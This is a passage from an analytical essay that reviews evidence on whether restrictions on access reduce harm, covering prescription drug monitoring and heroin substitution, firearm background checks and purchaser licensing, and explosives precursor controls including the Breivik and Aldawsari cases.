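*Prescription drug monitoring programs operational characteristics and fatal heroin poisoning* (Martins and colleagues, 2019) found that heroin deaths were higher after states adopted monitoring programs in general. But states whose programs proactively send out alerts about unusual prescribing had 6% fewer heroin deaths than states with weak programs or none. Perhaps alerts direct attention to the patients and doctors who most need it, while a general duty to check also leads doctors to refuse patients to avoid the hassle.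 However, states chose their own programs, and those with alerts may also have had better addiction treatment or less heroin.

*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* linked mandates to about 520 fewer deaths from natural opioids and 120 fewer from methadone per 300 million people. Laws that gave doctors access to the database had similar results for these drugs, but deaths from synthetic opioids rose by about 380 per 300 million. Counting only deaths from prescription drugs would have made both policies look successful.

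*State prescription drug monitoring programs and fatal drug overdoses* (2017) used data from 1999 to 2014 and found that the programs reduced neither prescription-opioid deaths nor total overdose deaths. In states that had run a program for at least five years, deaths from both illicit drugs and legal narcotics were significantly higher than expected. Substitution can't explain the extra deaths from legal narcotics, which suggests that these states had a worsening drug problem for other reasons.

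David Fink and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of prescription drug monitoring programs in 2018 and found little or no evidence that the programs work, according to AJMC's *Study finds prescription drug monitoring programs ineffective* (2018). Three of the studies found that heroin deaths had risen. Later findings are still mixed. In a 2025 summary quoted by Drug Policy Facts, Joshi and colleagues cite several studies in which prescription-opioid deaths fell, others that found no meaningful link, and one in which total overdose deaths rose significantly.

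### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree about when a state started monitoring prescriptions. New York had a program in 1972 but did not require doctors to check the database until 2013. The state therefore counts as monitored throughout the opioid epidemic if researchers use the first law, but as unmonitored for most of it if they use the mandate. Balestra and colleagues count a program only from when doctors, pharmacists or police could search the database directly. They point out that earlier studies generally used the date in the legislation or didn't explain their choice.

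The timing of the mandates is a more serious problem, because it makes their effects easy to confuse with those of a change to OxyContin, a widely misused brand of oxycodone. In August 2010, the manufacturer replaced OxyContin with a pill that was much harder to crush, and heroin deaths began to climb across the country. Most of the early mandates took effect between 2011 and 2013. In Kentucky, heroin deaths rose by 279% from 2010 to 2012, according to *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, but the state's mandate began only in July 2012.

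The parallel trends assumption fails if the new pill had a larger effect in the states that went on to pass mandates. Kentucky was in a cluster of states with heavy OxyContin misuse, so its heroin deaths would probably have risen unusually fast even without a mandate. This may explain part of KC and colleagues' 50% estimate. The problem affects Balestra and colleagues' study less because states introduced electronic databases over a much longer period.

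Pain-clinic laws may also have pushed some people towards heroin by closing clinics, and a researcher could mistake that effect for a mandate's. Florida had more than 900 pain clinics by 2010, and 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices worked there. Many customers came from other states. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) estimated which states had depended on these clinics. Heroin deaths in those states rose 4.5-fold between August 2010 and the end of 2014, compared with 3.5-fold elsewhere, and their trend changed most clearly in October 2011, when Florida's full set of restrictions took effect. Balestra and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they allowed for pain-clinic laws.

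Fentanyl makes the later data hard to interpret. Evans and colleagues ended their main comparison of states in 2012 because deaths from synthetic opioids rose sharply in 2013. Death certificates also don't separate the drugs cleanly. Between 20% and 25% of certificates for drug poisonings list no specific drug, and a certificate that lists both heroin and fentanyl counts in both categories.

States also differed before they adopted their programs. Across 28 states, heroin deaths and prescription-opioid deaths tended to move in the same direction between 2010 and 2012, according to *Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*. If people had only been switching from one drug to the other, the states with the largest falls in prescription-opioid deaths should have had the largest increases in heroin deaths. A likely explanation is that addiction was spreading faster in some states than in others, which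 would raise both kinds of death and give legislators a reason to act. Balestra and colleagues looked for diverging trends before each program began and found significant differences in 3 of 91 tests, no more than expected by chance.

### The new OxyContin pill

The change to OxyContin gives a cleaner test of substitution than any monitoring law. Each pill contained enough oxycodone for 12 hours of pain relief, and people who misused it would crush the pill to snort or inject the whole dose at once. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old pill on August 5, 2010, and four days later began shipping only a new version that turned gummy when crushed, which made it hard to snort or inject. People could still swallow too many pills, and some found ways to defeat the new design, but surveys suggest that OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% by 2014.

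Purdue changed the pill for everyone without vetting buyers, but the change still shows what people do when they suddenly lose access to a drug. Purdue was the only legal maker of the original pill, so no other company could supply it. After a state passes a monitoring law, dealers could bring in the same pills from a state with weaker rules, so fewer users would need to switch to heroin.

The new pill arrived everywhere at once, so researchers had no untouched states to use for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states according to how much they had to lose. From 2004 to 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, Rhode Island should have had a larger increase in heroin deaths than Illinois. Their basic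 model is:

Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + dₜ × Mᵢ + eᵢₜ

Here D is the heroin death rate in state i and year t, and M is the state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. Lasting differences between states are covered by a, nationwide changes by g, and e is the unexplained remainder. The researchers were mainly interested in d, which measures how closely heroin deaths followed earlier OxyContin misuse in each year, compared with 2009.

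Before the change, d was close to zero every year, so heroin deaths were no higher, and grew no faster, in states with more OxyContin misuse. From 2011, d rose sharply. By 2013, a state with one percentage point more initial misuse had about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, and its misuse had fallen by about 0.8 points more. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of OxyContin misuse that the new pill removed.

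Alpert, Powell and Pacula then estimated that heroin deaths would have risen by 21% between 2010 and 2013 in a state with no initial OxyContin misuse. Nationally, they rose by 101%. On this basis, the new pill caused as much as 80% of the increase. That figure is an extrapolation, because even Illinois had some misuse.

The main finding held up when the researchers tested other explanations. It hardly changed when they accounted for monitoring programs, mandates and pain-clinic laws, or when they left out Florida. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. Heroin prices had not fallen faster in the most affected states.

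Evans, Lieber and Power tested every month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point in the national data. They fitted one curve to the data before each month and another to the data after it, then chose the month where the trend changed most clearly. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped growing in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths began to climb steeply in September. None of the seven other opioids that federal regulators track showed a significant downward turn in that quarter, which suggests that doctors had not suddenly become more cautious about opioids in general.

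Heroin use was already growing before 2010. Evans and colleagues show that the price of a pure gram fell from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 by 2012. This helps explain why so many people could afford heroin as a substitute, but a decline over three decades can't explain a sudden change in one month. Monitoring databases don't explain it either, because heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states that had a program before 2010 as in states that adopted one later. Monitoring was therefore probably not the main cause of the national heroin epidemic, though it could have contributed.

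Neither team found that the new pill saved lives overall. Evans and colleagues could not rule out that each prescription-opioid death the change prevented was offset by one additional heroin death. Alpert, Powell and Pacula found no significant effect on total overdose deaths, but this result is weaker than their heroin result because prescription-opioid deaths had already been rising faster in high-misuse states and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall in total deaths.

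The national total also combines states with different results. Evans and colleagues divided the states into four groups by their earlier oxycodone supply and their earlier heroin death rate, a rough measure of how easily people could buy heroin. After the change, the combined death rate from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in every group except the states with plenty of both drugs. Like KC and colleagues' results, this suggests that a restriction can save lives where the substitute is hard to find.

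### How many switched, and how much deadlier heroin was

Few ordinary patients move to heroin. People who misuse painkillers, particularly by inhaling or injecting them, are most at risk, according to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*. Estimates of s therefore depend heavily on whom researchers count as blocked.

To study prescription monitoring, Balestra and colleagues combined insurance records with a national drug survey. The number of people who said they had ever used heroin rose by 9% after a database came into use. Their preferred estimate is that one person started using heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids, which makes s about 0.17. The best-known figure for OxyContin comes from a survey of people in addiction treatment. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those people had chosen heroin,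 or about 23% of everyone surveyed. Only 3% had stopped misusing drugs. The survey probably exaggerates switching because it missed anyone who quit without treatment.

Evans and colleagues provide figures for a rough estimate of r. About 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Heroin is therefore about 3.3 times as deadly on this measure. The formula then gives:

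| Source of the switching estimate | s | s × r, if r is 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring databases | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Survey of OxyContin users in treatment | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Level at which the benefit disappears | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If these numbers were right, both restrictions would have reduced deaths, because s × r would be below 1. But Balestra and colleagues found that monitoring left total opioid deaths unchanged. If that is correct, s × r must have been about 1, and with one in six people switching, r would have to be about 6.

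The gap most likely exists because the people who switched were at higher risk than the rest. Many of those who lost a prescription were ordinary patients at little risk of an overdose. The sixth who turned to heroin were probably much more dependent, and would have accounted for far more than a sixth of the group's deaths. An average s does not show this difference, as in the earlier example of the expert attackers.

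Alpert, Powell and Pacula's result raises the same problem. One percentage point of the population is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so the result amounts to about 3.1 additional heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. If 0.5% of heroin users die each year, that many deaths would require about 620 users. Either well over half of those 1,000 people switched, or the new heroin users were in much more danger than the average user, perhaps because they were inexperienced. The surveys may also have missed many people who misused OxyContin, in which case the true share who switched would be smaller.

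None of these values is fixed. Fentanyl made each switch more dangerous, so r was probably higher in 2016 than in 2011, even for someone with the same habits.

### Existing users and people who never start

The evidence so far mostly concerns people who were already using opioids when a restriction arrived, but a restriction can also prevent others from becoming dependent. Evans and colleagues report that 79% of people who had used heroin in the past month had started taking painkillers recreationally at a younger age than they first tried heroin. Someone who never starts misusing painkillers is less likely to need a substitute for them.

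This benefit takes longer to appear than the harm. In an invented example, a restriction causes 30 additional deaths among existing users in its first year, and this number falls by 3 each year as people recover or die. It prevents no deaths among potential new users in the first year, 3 in the second, 6 in the third and so on. The restriction would prevent as many deaths as it caused in the sixth year, but the running totals would not be equal until the end of the eleventh. A study of only the first three years would therefore find that the restriction increased deaths.

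Some evidence suggests that monitoring reduces the number of people who start taking opioids. Balestra and colleagues found that prescriptions to patients with no recent opioid use fell by about 22.5% after a database came into use, a larger fall than for prescriptions overall. They also cite Grecu, Dave and Saffer (2019), who found that mandates reduced opioid deaths among younger adults. Younger people have had less time to become dependent, so the benefit should appear among them first. But most people who receive a first prescription never become addicted, so new addictions may not have fallen by the same proportion as first prescriptions.

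Evans and colleagues estimated that the new OxyContin pill might eventually prevent only about 120 heroin and opioid deaths a year, even after the number of existing users had fallen. Recreational painkiller use dropped by 17% between 2010 and 2014, but such use carried a small yearly risk of death, and they assumed that no more than a tenth of these users moved to heroin in a year. They also warned that reaching that point could take a decade or more, because heroin users who die of an overdose typically do so five to ten years after starting.

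That estimate assumed that heroin would stay about as dangerous as before. Powell and Pacula extended the comparison between states to 2017 and found that deaths from fentanyl and cocaine later rose disproportionately in states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010. Total overdose deaths had shown no clear change in the first three years, but they then grew faster in these states too. They suggest that the first wave of switchers enlarged the illegal market and that dealers then expanded into other drugs. If they are right, a restriction can also endanger people who never used the product it removed, because illegal suppliers who gain customers from the restriction go on to find others.

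## What firearm background checks achieved

Someone who loses an opioid prescription may turn to a far more dangerous drug, but a barred gun buyer who finds a private seller gets the same gun. This means r is close to 1 for guns in the formula for a gate's net benefit, and a background check is much less likely to backfire than a restriction on opioids. It could still achieve very little if most of the people it blocks buy elsewhere. Studies that followed people whom dealers turned away have found a modest benefit, while studies that compared violence in whole states before and after a change in the law have usually found none for checks alone.

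### Buyers who were turned away

In 1991 California began to refuse handguns to people convicted of a violent misdemeanour, such as assault or brandishing a gun, in the previous ten years. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (2002), in *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants*, compared 986 people whom the state denied that year with 787 people who had similar records but had bought a handgun in 1989 or 1990, when the law still allowed it. Everyone was between 21 and 34. The researchers then looked for new arrests over the next three years:

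| Arrested at least once for | Denied in 1991 | Bought in 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|
| A gun or violent crime | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Any other crime | 22.8% | 21.3% |

After adjustment for age, sex and criminal history, the denied group's rate of first arrest for a gun or violent crime was about 22% lower than the buyers', though the data are consistent with anything from a 4% to a 37% reduction. Arrests for other crimes, such as petty theft and drink-driving, hardly differed between the groups. This is the best reason to think the denial itself lowered the rate of gun and violent crime arrests. If the denied group had simply been more law-abiding, or if the police had been making fewer arrests by then, arrests for theft should have been lower too.

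The two groups applied in different years, so a change that affected only violent crime could still explain part of the gap. The effect also seems to fade. When the researchers counted repeat arrests as well as first ones, the reduction shrank to about 11%, which could be due to chance. Perhaps some of the denied buyers had found a gun by then. But the researchers suspect their comparison understates the benefit, because people who tried to buy a handgun just after a well-publicised ban may have been unusually willing to break the law.

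An earlier California study, *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase to persons* (1999), gave a similar result for more serious offenders. It compared convicted felons whom the state had denied handguns with legal buyers who had been arrested for a felony but not convicted. The buyers were 21% more likely to commit a later gun offence and 24% more likely to commit a later violent one. The groups were poorly matched, but one would normally expect convicted felons to reoffend more, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of denial.

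For the denied misdemeanants, s × r was about 0.78, meaning that about 78% of the violence expected from them still happened. This figure includes attacks with fists and knives, because California's records did not reliably show which violent crimes involved a gun. Denial may therefore have reduced their gun violence by more than 22%.

Background checks also depend on complete records. Federal law bars anyone a court has committed to a psychiatric hospital from buying a gun, but the dealer's check can't find a commitment that the state never reported. Connecticut began sending these records to the national system in 2007. *Preventing Gun Violence Involving People with Serious Mental Illness* (Swanson et al., 2013) found that violent crime then fell substantially among people whose mental-health history disqualified them. But fewer than one in ten of the patients in the study had such a history,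 and the others committed most of the violent crime.

### No visible change across a state

In 1991, California also began requiring private sellers to route their sales through a licensed dealer, who would run a check. Researchers call this a comprehensive background check law. *California's comprehensive background check and misdemeanor violence prohibition policies and firearm mortality* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues, 2019) studied the law together with the ban on violent misdemeanants. It found no net change in the state's firearm homicide rate over the next ten years, even though the ban seemed to reduce violence among the people denied.

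These numbers are compatible. If denial reduced the share of people arrested for gun or violent crime by 3.8 percentage points, as in the table, then the 986 denials prevented about 37 people from being arrested over three years, in a state of about 30 million. The total would be larger if it included older applicants, later years, and people who never applied because they knew they would fail. But even several times as many would be too few to distinguish from the normal variation in California's crime statistics.

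Studies of other states have mostly had results similar to California's. Indiana and Tennessee repealed their comprehensive background check laws, and Kagawa and colleagues found no evidence that either the laws or their repeal affected homicide or suicide, according to The Trace (2019), a news outlet that covers gun violence. Kagawa accepted that people who are denied guns have lower arrest rates, but said that "at the state level, you're not seeing the impact."

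The largest natural experiment was the Brady Act, the federal law that required licensed dealers nationwide to run checks from 1994. Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, compared the 32 states where the act imposed new rules with the 18 states and the District of Columbia that already had similar ones. Adult homicide rates changed in much the same way in both groups. The only clear difference was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, which was larger in states where the act had introduced a waiting period as well as a check.

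This comparison may have missed some of the benefit. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crimes in strict states often come from more permissive ones. If the Brady Act made it harder for traffickers to buy guns in the 32 states, it would also have saved lives in the 18 comparison states, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups.

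### What a null result can rule out

Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues (2026) studied gun robberies and gun assaults in *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies*, because homicides are rare enough that a modest effect is hard to detect. They examined five states that extended checks to private sales between 2013 and 2018: Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. For each state they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without such a law, chosen to closely track the real state's crime rate before the change. Any gap between the two rates afterwards is the estimated effect of the law. As a further test, they estimated the effect on knife assaults and robberies without guns, which the law should not have changed.

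The study found no detectable effect on any of the four crimes. Gun robberies were 0.5 per 100,000 people higher than expected, with a margin of error from 9.7 lower to 8.4 higher. The average rate was only about 30 per 100,000, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly a third to a rise of more than a quarter. Robbery and assault were more common than homicide, but their rates were more erratic and police reporting was patchy. One state was missing more than 60% of its data on gun assaults.

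Combining data from more states and years gives a narrower range. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after each came into force. With background-check laws, the firearm homicide rate was an estimated 7% higher than without them (range 7% lower to 23% higher), and firearm suicides were 4% lower (range 11% lower to 4% higher). A large reduction in firearm homicide therefore looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

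The California comparisons would also lead us to expect only a small effect. Suppose the people a check would deny commit a fifth of a state's gun violence, and denial reduces their violence by 22%. The state's total would then fall by 4.4%, too little for either study to have detected. The one-fifth share is hypothetical, and the true share may well be lower.

Charbonneau and colleagues list four studies that compared many states over time and did link comprehensive background checks to lower homicide. Such studies often can't separate the effect of one gun law from the effects of others the same states passed, and with only 50 states to compare, the estimates are sensitive to the choice of statistical model. When Charbonneau and colleagues tested several standard regression models on simulated data, every model produced false positives more often than it should have.

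### How people get guns without passing a check

A background check can prevent a shooting only if the law bars the person from having a gun, the record is in the system, the check takes place, and the person has no other way to get a gun. Each of these conditions often fails.

**The law lets many dangerous people buy guns.** Wintemute and colleagues describe an earlier study of 5,923 Californians who passed a background check and legally bought handguns in 1977. Buyers with a past misdemeanour conviction were more than seven times as likely as those with a clean record to be charged with a crime later. Among men, those with two or more convictions for violent misdemeanours were 15 times as likely to be charged with murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. California has since barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns, but *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics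 associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime*, published in 2024, found that a criminal record still predicted later arrests for gun violence among people who passed the check.

**Some records are missing from the databases used for checks.** The Virginia Tech shooter is the best-known example, and Swanson's work in Connecticut suggests that he was far from the only person better reporting could have stopped. Domestic-violence restraining orders can be missing too. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found moderate evidence that barring people under these orders from having guns reduces killings of intimate partners, and advised states to make sure the orders appear in the databases. Misuse by people whose records are missing is comparatively easy to prevent, because the state already knows who they are.

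**Some sales go ahead before the check is finished.** A check can delay a sale for only three days, so some barred buyers get through. According to Wintemute and colleagues, 3,353 barred people, most of them felons, obtained guns this way between the opening of the national system in November 1998 and the end of 1999, and only 442 gave them up. California closed this gap by making buyers wait until officials reach a decision.

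**Private sales often happen without a background check, even where the law requires one.** Surveys suggest that Americans get between 28% and 43% of their guns from someone other than a licensed dealer. After California required private sales to go through dealers, about 40% of the state's sales records should have been for private transfers, but fewer than 10% were marked that way. In Colorado and Washington, the number of checks changed little after similar laws took effect. In a 2019 national survey cited by Charbonneau and colleagues, 22% of gun owners had obtained their latest gun without a check, even in states that required one. A private seller who ignores the law runs little risk, because a sale between two acquaintances leaves no record.

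The null results are weak evidence about what background checks themselves would achieve, because with compliance this low, the comprehensive check laws may not have led to many more checks.

**Straw purchasers pass the background check and buy guns for someone else.** Federal trafficking investigations have found straw purchases to be the second most common source of crime guns. Better records don't help, since the person at the counter is eligible, but limiting how many guns each person can buy may. Wintemute and colleagues cite a study of a Virginia law that allowed each buyer one handgun a month. Before the law, 35% of the relevant gun traces from five north-eastern states led back to Virginia, and afterwards 16% did. The limit made it slower to supply a street market through a few people with clean records.

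**People can make their own guns.** A buyer can assemble a working gun from a kit or print parts of one, and for years anyone could buy many of these kits without a check. A 2022 federal rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, treats many kits as firearms. Home-made guns were rare in the 1990s, so they can't explain why studies of that period found no effect from checks, but they could weaken checks in future.

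### Where jail inmates got their guns

Cook, Parker and Pollack (2015), in *Sources of guns to dangerous people*, asked 99 inmates of the jail that serves Chicago how they had obtained their guns. Very few had bought one directly from a shop, and theft was also rare. They got most of their guns from friends, relatives and other people they knew, often by buying or trading for them but sometimes by borrowing or sharing them. By the time a gun reached the inmate, it might have changed hands several times since the last background check.

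Wintemute and colleagues cite an older survey with different results, which covered state prisoners in 1991, before the Brady Act. Among those who had used a handgun in their crime, purchases from licensed dealers were as common as purchases from illegal sellers such as drug dealers and fences. The two surveys covered different populations and asked different questions, so they can't measure the change precisely, but they are consistent with the checks pushing criminals out of gun shops. Many states already ran checks in 1991, and half of the prisoners who had bought their latest handgun illegally said they had avoided shops because of the checks.

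The Chicago interviews also help explain why displacement isn't complete. Inmates were wary of dealing with strangers, who might be informers or undercover police, and of getting a gun already fired in a crime. Getting a gun was fairly easy for someone with the right friends but harder for others, perhaps including many of the misdemeanants who walked into a Californian gun shop and gave their real names. The people a check blocks are therefore a poor sample of those who commit gun crime, because they are the ones who tried a shop first.

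### Licensing in Connecticut and Missouri

Some states make buyers obtain a licence, often called a permit to purchase, before they can buy a gun from anyone. The background check is then part of the application for the permit. Connecticut introduced such a law for handguns in 1995, and Missouri repealed one in 2007. In both states, the firearm homicide rate moved in the direction that supporters of licensing would predict:

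| Change in the law | Study | Estimated effect on firearm homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts licensing | Rudolph and colleagues (2015), first ten years | 40% lower |
| Connecticut adopts licensing | McCourt and colleagues (2020), to 2017 | 28% lower |
| Missouri repeals licensing | Webster and colleagues (2014), to 2010 | 23% higher |
| Missouri repeals licensing | McCourt and colleagues (2020), to 2017 | 47% higher |

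Neither Rudolph nor Webster found a matching change in homicides committed without guns, so a general rise or fall in violence is less likely to explain the results. McCourt and colleagues also looked at Maryland and Pennsylvania, which required checks at the point of sale but no licence, and found no comparable benefit.

These effects are surprisingly large. Few criminals buy from gun shops, so licensing can't reduce gun homicide by 40% just by blocking a few more barred buyers there. Either licensing works in some broader way, or the estimates are too high.

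These estimates may well be too high. Each rests on a single state, and any other change there at around the same time would be counted as an effect of the law. Missouri later loosened several other gun laws, as *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* describes, so some of the harm attributed to the repeal in the longer follow-up may have come from those changes. The Connecticut result depends on the method of comparison. Rudolph and colleagues' synthetic Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, a small state where a few dozen more or fewer killings can change the rate substantially. A review of the method, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, reports that difference-in-differences gave a smaller reduction than synthetic control did.

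The same review found that a handful of academics had written most of the 17 studies that used synthetic controls to examine gun laws. One person had co-authored seven of them. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and several of these academics also published the null results on comprehensive checks, which suggests they weren't just looking for evidence that gun laws work. But studies by independent teams using different data would add more confidence than another paper on Connecticut.

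Some later work looks beyond the two states. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, used data from 48 states for 1976 to 2022. Permit requirements were associated with an 18.3% lower firearm homicide rate, while universal checks without a permit showed no association. The estimate is less than half of Rudolph's and probably more realistic, though states that require permits may differ from the rest in ways that no statistical adjustment fully captures. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* also linked permits for all firearms to fewer gun deaths, both in the states that required them and in neighboring states, which fits the idea that permits make it harder to buy guns for resale elsewhere.

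### RAND's ratings

The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature five times, and RAND (2026) published the final scheduled edition in January. It covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first, and expresses more confidence than before that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both total and firearm homicides. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the ratings:

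| Policy | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by licensed dealers | Fewer firearm homicides | Moderate |
| Checks extended to private sales | Fewer total homicides | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer total and firearm homicides | Limited |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited |

Private-sale checks get a better rating than permits, but this doesn't necessarily reverse the lesson of Connecticut and Missouri, because the ratings describe how much good research points the same way rather than the size of the effect. RAND's *The Science of Gun Policy* uses "moderate" when at least two studies found significant effects in the same direction and no study with equally strong methods contradicted them. A law that few states have changed can have a large effect and still get a low rating.

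The rating for private-sale checks also looks generous, because the review covers research published only up to the end of 2024 and so misses Charbonneau's newer null result. Charbonneau and colleagues accept that there is some evidence for checks by licensed dealers, but consider it unclear whether extending them to private sales without requiring a permit reduces firearm homicides further. Together, these findings suggest that dealer checks probably help a little, permits probably help more, and private-sale checks without permits have not yet been shown to have much effect.

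### Why a licence may do more than a check at the counter

Supporters of licensing usually attribute its advantage to accountability. *Firearm Purchaser Licensing*, by Villarreal, Barnhorst, Swanson and colleagues, argues that licensing makes both buyers and sellers responsible for keeping guns from people the law disqualifies. The report ranks licensing among the most effective policies against gun violence, a stronger claim than RAND's "limited" rating supports.

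In Connecticut, applicants for a gun permit go to the local police in person and complete eight hours of safety training. A straw purchaser who would sign a form in a shop may be less willing to do so in front of a police officer, particularly if officials also take fingerprints. The police are also more likely than a busy shop assistant to spot a false identity document.

A licence also makes the rule on private sales easier to follow and enforce. The seller only has to ask to see the buyer's licence, whereas without licences the two have to visit a dealer and pay for a check. Charbonneau and colleagues suspect that checks on private transfers are especially hard to enforce without a permit system, and the low compliance in California, Colorado and Washington supports this.

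Licensing may also help by delaying purchases. An application takes days or weeks, and the buyer can't get a gun until the authorities approve it. A dealer's check may take only minutes, and if it takes too long, the sale can go ahead without a result. According to Napoletano, RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. Ludwig and Cook's results on suicide among older people are consistent with this. Waiting can prevent an impulsive act even if the buyer has a clean record and eventually gets the gun, so part of licensing's benefit may come from the delay rather than from identifying dangerous people.

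Finally, the trouble of getting a licence could reduce gun sales by discouraging people who don't want a gun very much, just as the trouble of checking the database caused most of the fall in opioid prescribing in Kentucky's emergency departments. Fewer guns in circulation would mean fewer to steal, lend or resell. But most of the buyers who gave up would have been harmless, and their loss belongs under F, the formula's term for false refusals, even though no official refused them.

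No study has yet separated these explanations. Connecticut's law introduced the police visit, the training and the permit together, and raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21. There is reasonably good evidence that the law as a whole reduced homicide, but it doesn't show how much a stricter identity check would have achieved without the training, the delay and the higher age limit.

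## What explosives licensing shows about rare, catastrophic misuse

Opioids and guns each kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so researchers can compare death rates across states and years. Most countries go years without a bombing that kills many people. The few people who might carry one out are also hidden among a huge number of ordinary customers, such as miners who buy explosives, farmers who buy fertiliser and hobbyists who buy chemicals. If vetting misses one bomber, dozens of people can die, but researchers may never be able to tell from casualty figures whether a vetting scheme made a difference.

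### Finished explosives and their ingredients

The Safe Explosives Act introduced permits for commercial explosives and barred three more groups from having them. ATF's *Safe Explosives Act FAQs* (2003) lists these as most foreign citizens, people dishonourably discharged from the military, and Americans who have renounced their citizenship. None of these characteristics is strong evidence that someone is planning a bombing, but officials can check all of them against records. The Act also lets ATF require manufacturers and importers to hand over samples, which help investigators identify explosives found at the scene of an attack.

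The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 bans sales of the most dangerous explosives precursors to the public, except for a few that governments may license. Other precursors can still be sold freely, but businesses must watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities within 24 hours. The regulation replaced a weaker one from 2013 and, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), has applied since February 2021.

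The European Commission justifies the regulation by citing several attacks with homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019, including the bombings in Brussels and Manchester. All happened after the EU adopted its first precursor rules. Those rules didn't stop every bomber, but we can't tell from a list of attacks how many others they stopped.

### Four ways to control a purchase

The most careful comparison of the options is the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), which a committee of experts wrote to advise the US government. It considers four strategies for shops and online sellers:

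- **A ban** on selling certain chemicals above a set amount or strength.
- **A licence to buy**, which could involve a background check and proof that the buyer needs the chemical.
- **A registry**, in which buyers show identification and sign for the purchase, but nobody decides whether they are eligible.
- **Existing controls plus other measures**, such as training shop staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour.

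The committee could not find an option that was at least as good as the others in every respect. A stricter rule might keep chemicals from more attackers, but it would cost more in lost sales and push more attackers towards other materials. This was a qualitative judgement, and the committee wanted a much more detailed analysis before the government chose an option.

Its best evidence on outcomes came from Europe, where countries had tried bans, licences and registries under the 2013 rules. Early signs suggested that less of the controlled chemicals remained on the market and that authorities could investigate suspicious incidents more easily, though businesses and users reported some adverse effects. The reduced supply and easier investigations are reasons to expect fewer attacks, but nobody had measured a fall.

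The committee assessed new controls only for non-commercial buyers, to avoid disrupting trade. Exempting businesses would let anyone who can pass as one avoid the controls, and European authorities had already found it hard to tell commercial and non-commercial buyers apart. Online sales add to the problem because the seller never meets the buyer and may not learn what the chemical is for.

### When bombers change materials

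Controls on a single chemical have a poor record. In Northern Ireland, the authorities restricted particular chemicals as the Provisional IRA came to rely on them. According to the National Academies, the group changed its tactics and kept doing as much damage, so s × r in the formula for a gate's net benefit was close to 1. Insurgents in Afghanistan also switched to other materials after the government restricted a fertiliser.

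The committee concluded that governments should control a group of chemicals together and revise the list as bombers adapt. This would still leave much of the problem unaddressed in the United States, where most recorded explosives incidents involve commercial products, such as gunpowder or the filling of fireworks, rather than homemade explosives. Terrorists can also switch from bombs to guns, knives or vehicles.

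The IRA and the Afghan insurgents had experienced bomb-makers, money and years to experiment. A lone attacker has none of these, and may give up or make a fatal mistake if their first choice of material is unavailable. Evidence from organised groups therefore probably overstates how easily an isolated amateur could switch materials. Researchers can't easily count the amateurs who gave up, because they leave little trace.

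### Two warnings in 2011

Suspicious-transaction reports can stop an attack by someone with no criminal record. In February 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who said he wanted the chemical for research. Agents discovered he was planning a bombing and arrested him the same month. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

A month after that report, Norway's security police received a similar warning. Anders Behring Breivik had bought chemicals from a Polish company, and his name came up in Global Shield, an American-led program in which customs services track shipments of precursors. Norwegian customs passed his name to the security police in March, according to CP24's *Norwegian killer was flagged in bomb operation*. The police did not act because the purchase was legal and they thought they had too little information to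 investigate. On July 22, Breivik bombed the government quarter in Oslo and then attacked a youth camp on the island of Utøya, killing 77 people in all.

Breivik had prepared for questions. He had registered a farming business, which gave him an ordinary reason to buy fertiliser, and he planned to explain one of his other purchases by saying that he was curing moose meat, a common practice in Norway. SBS News reported that he later wrote that he regretted placing his orders because he feared intelligence services would be watching the supplier, but this fear did not deter him.

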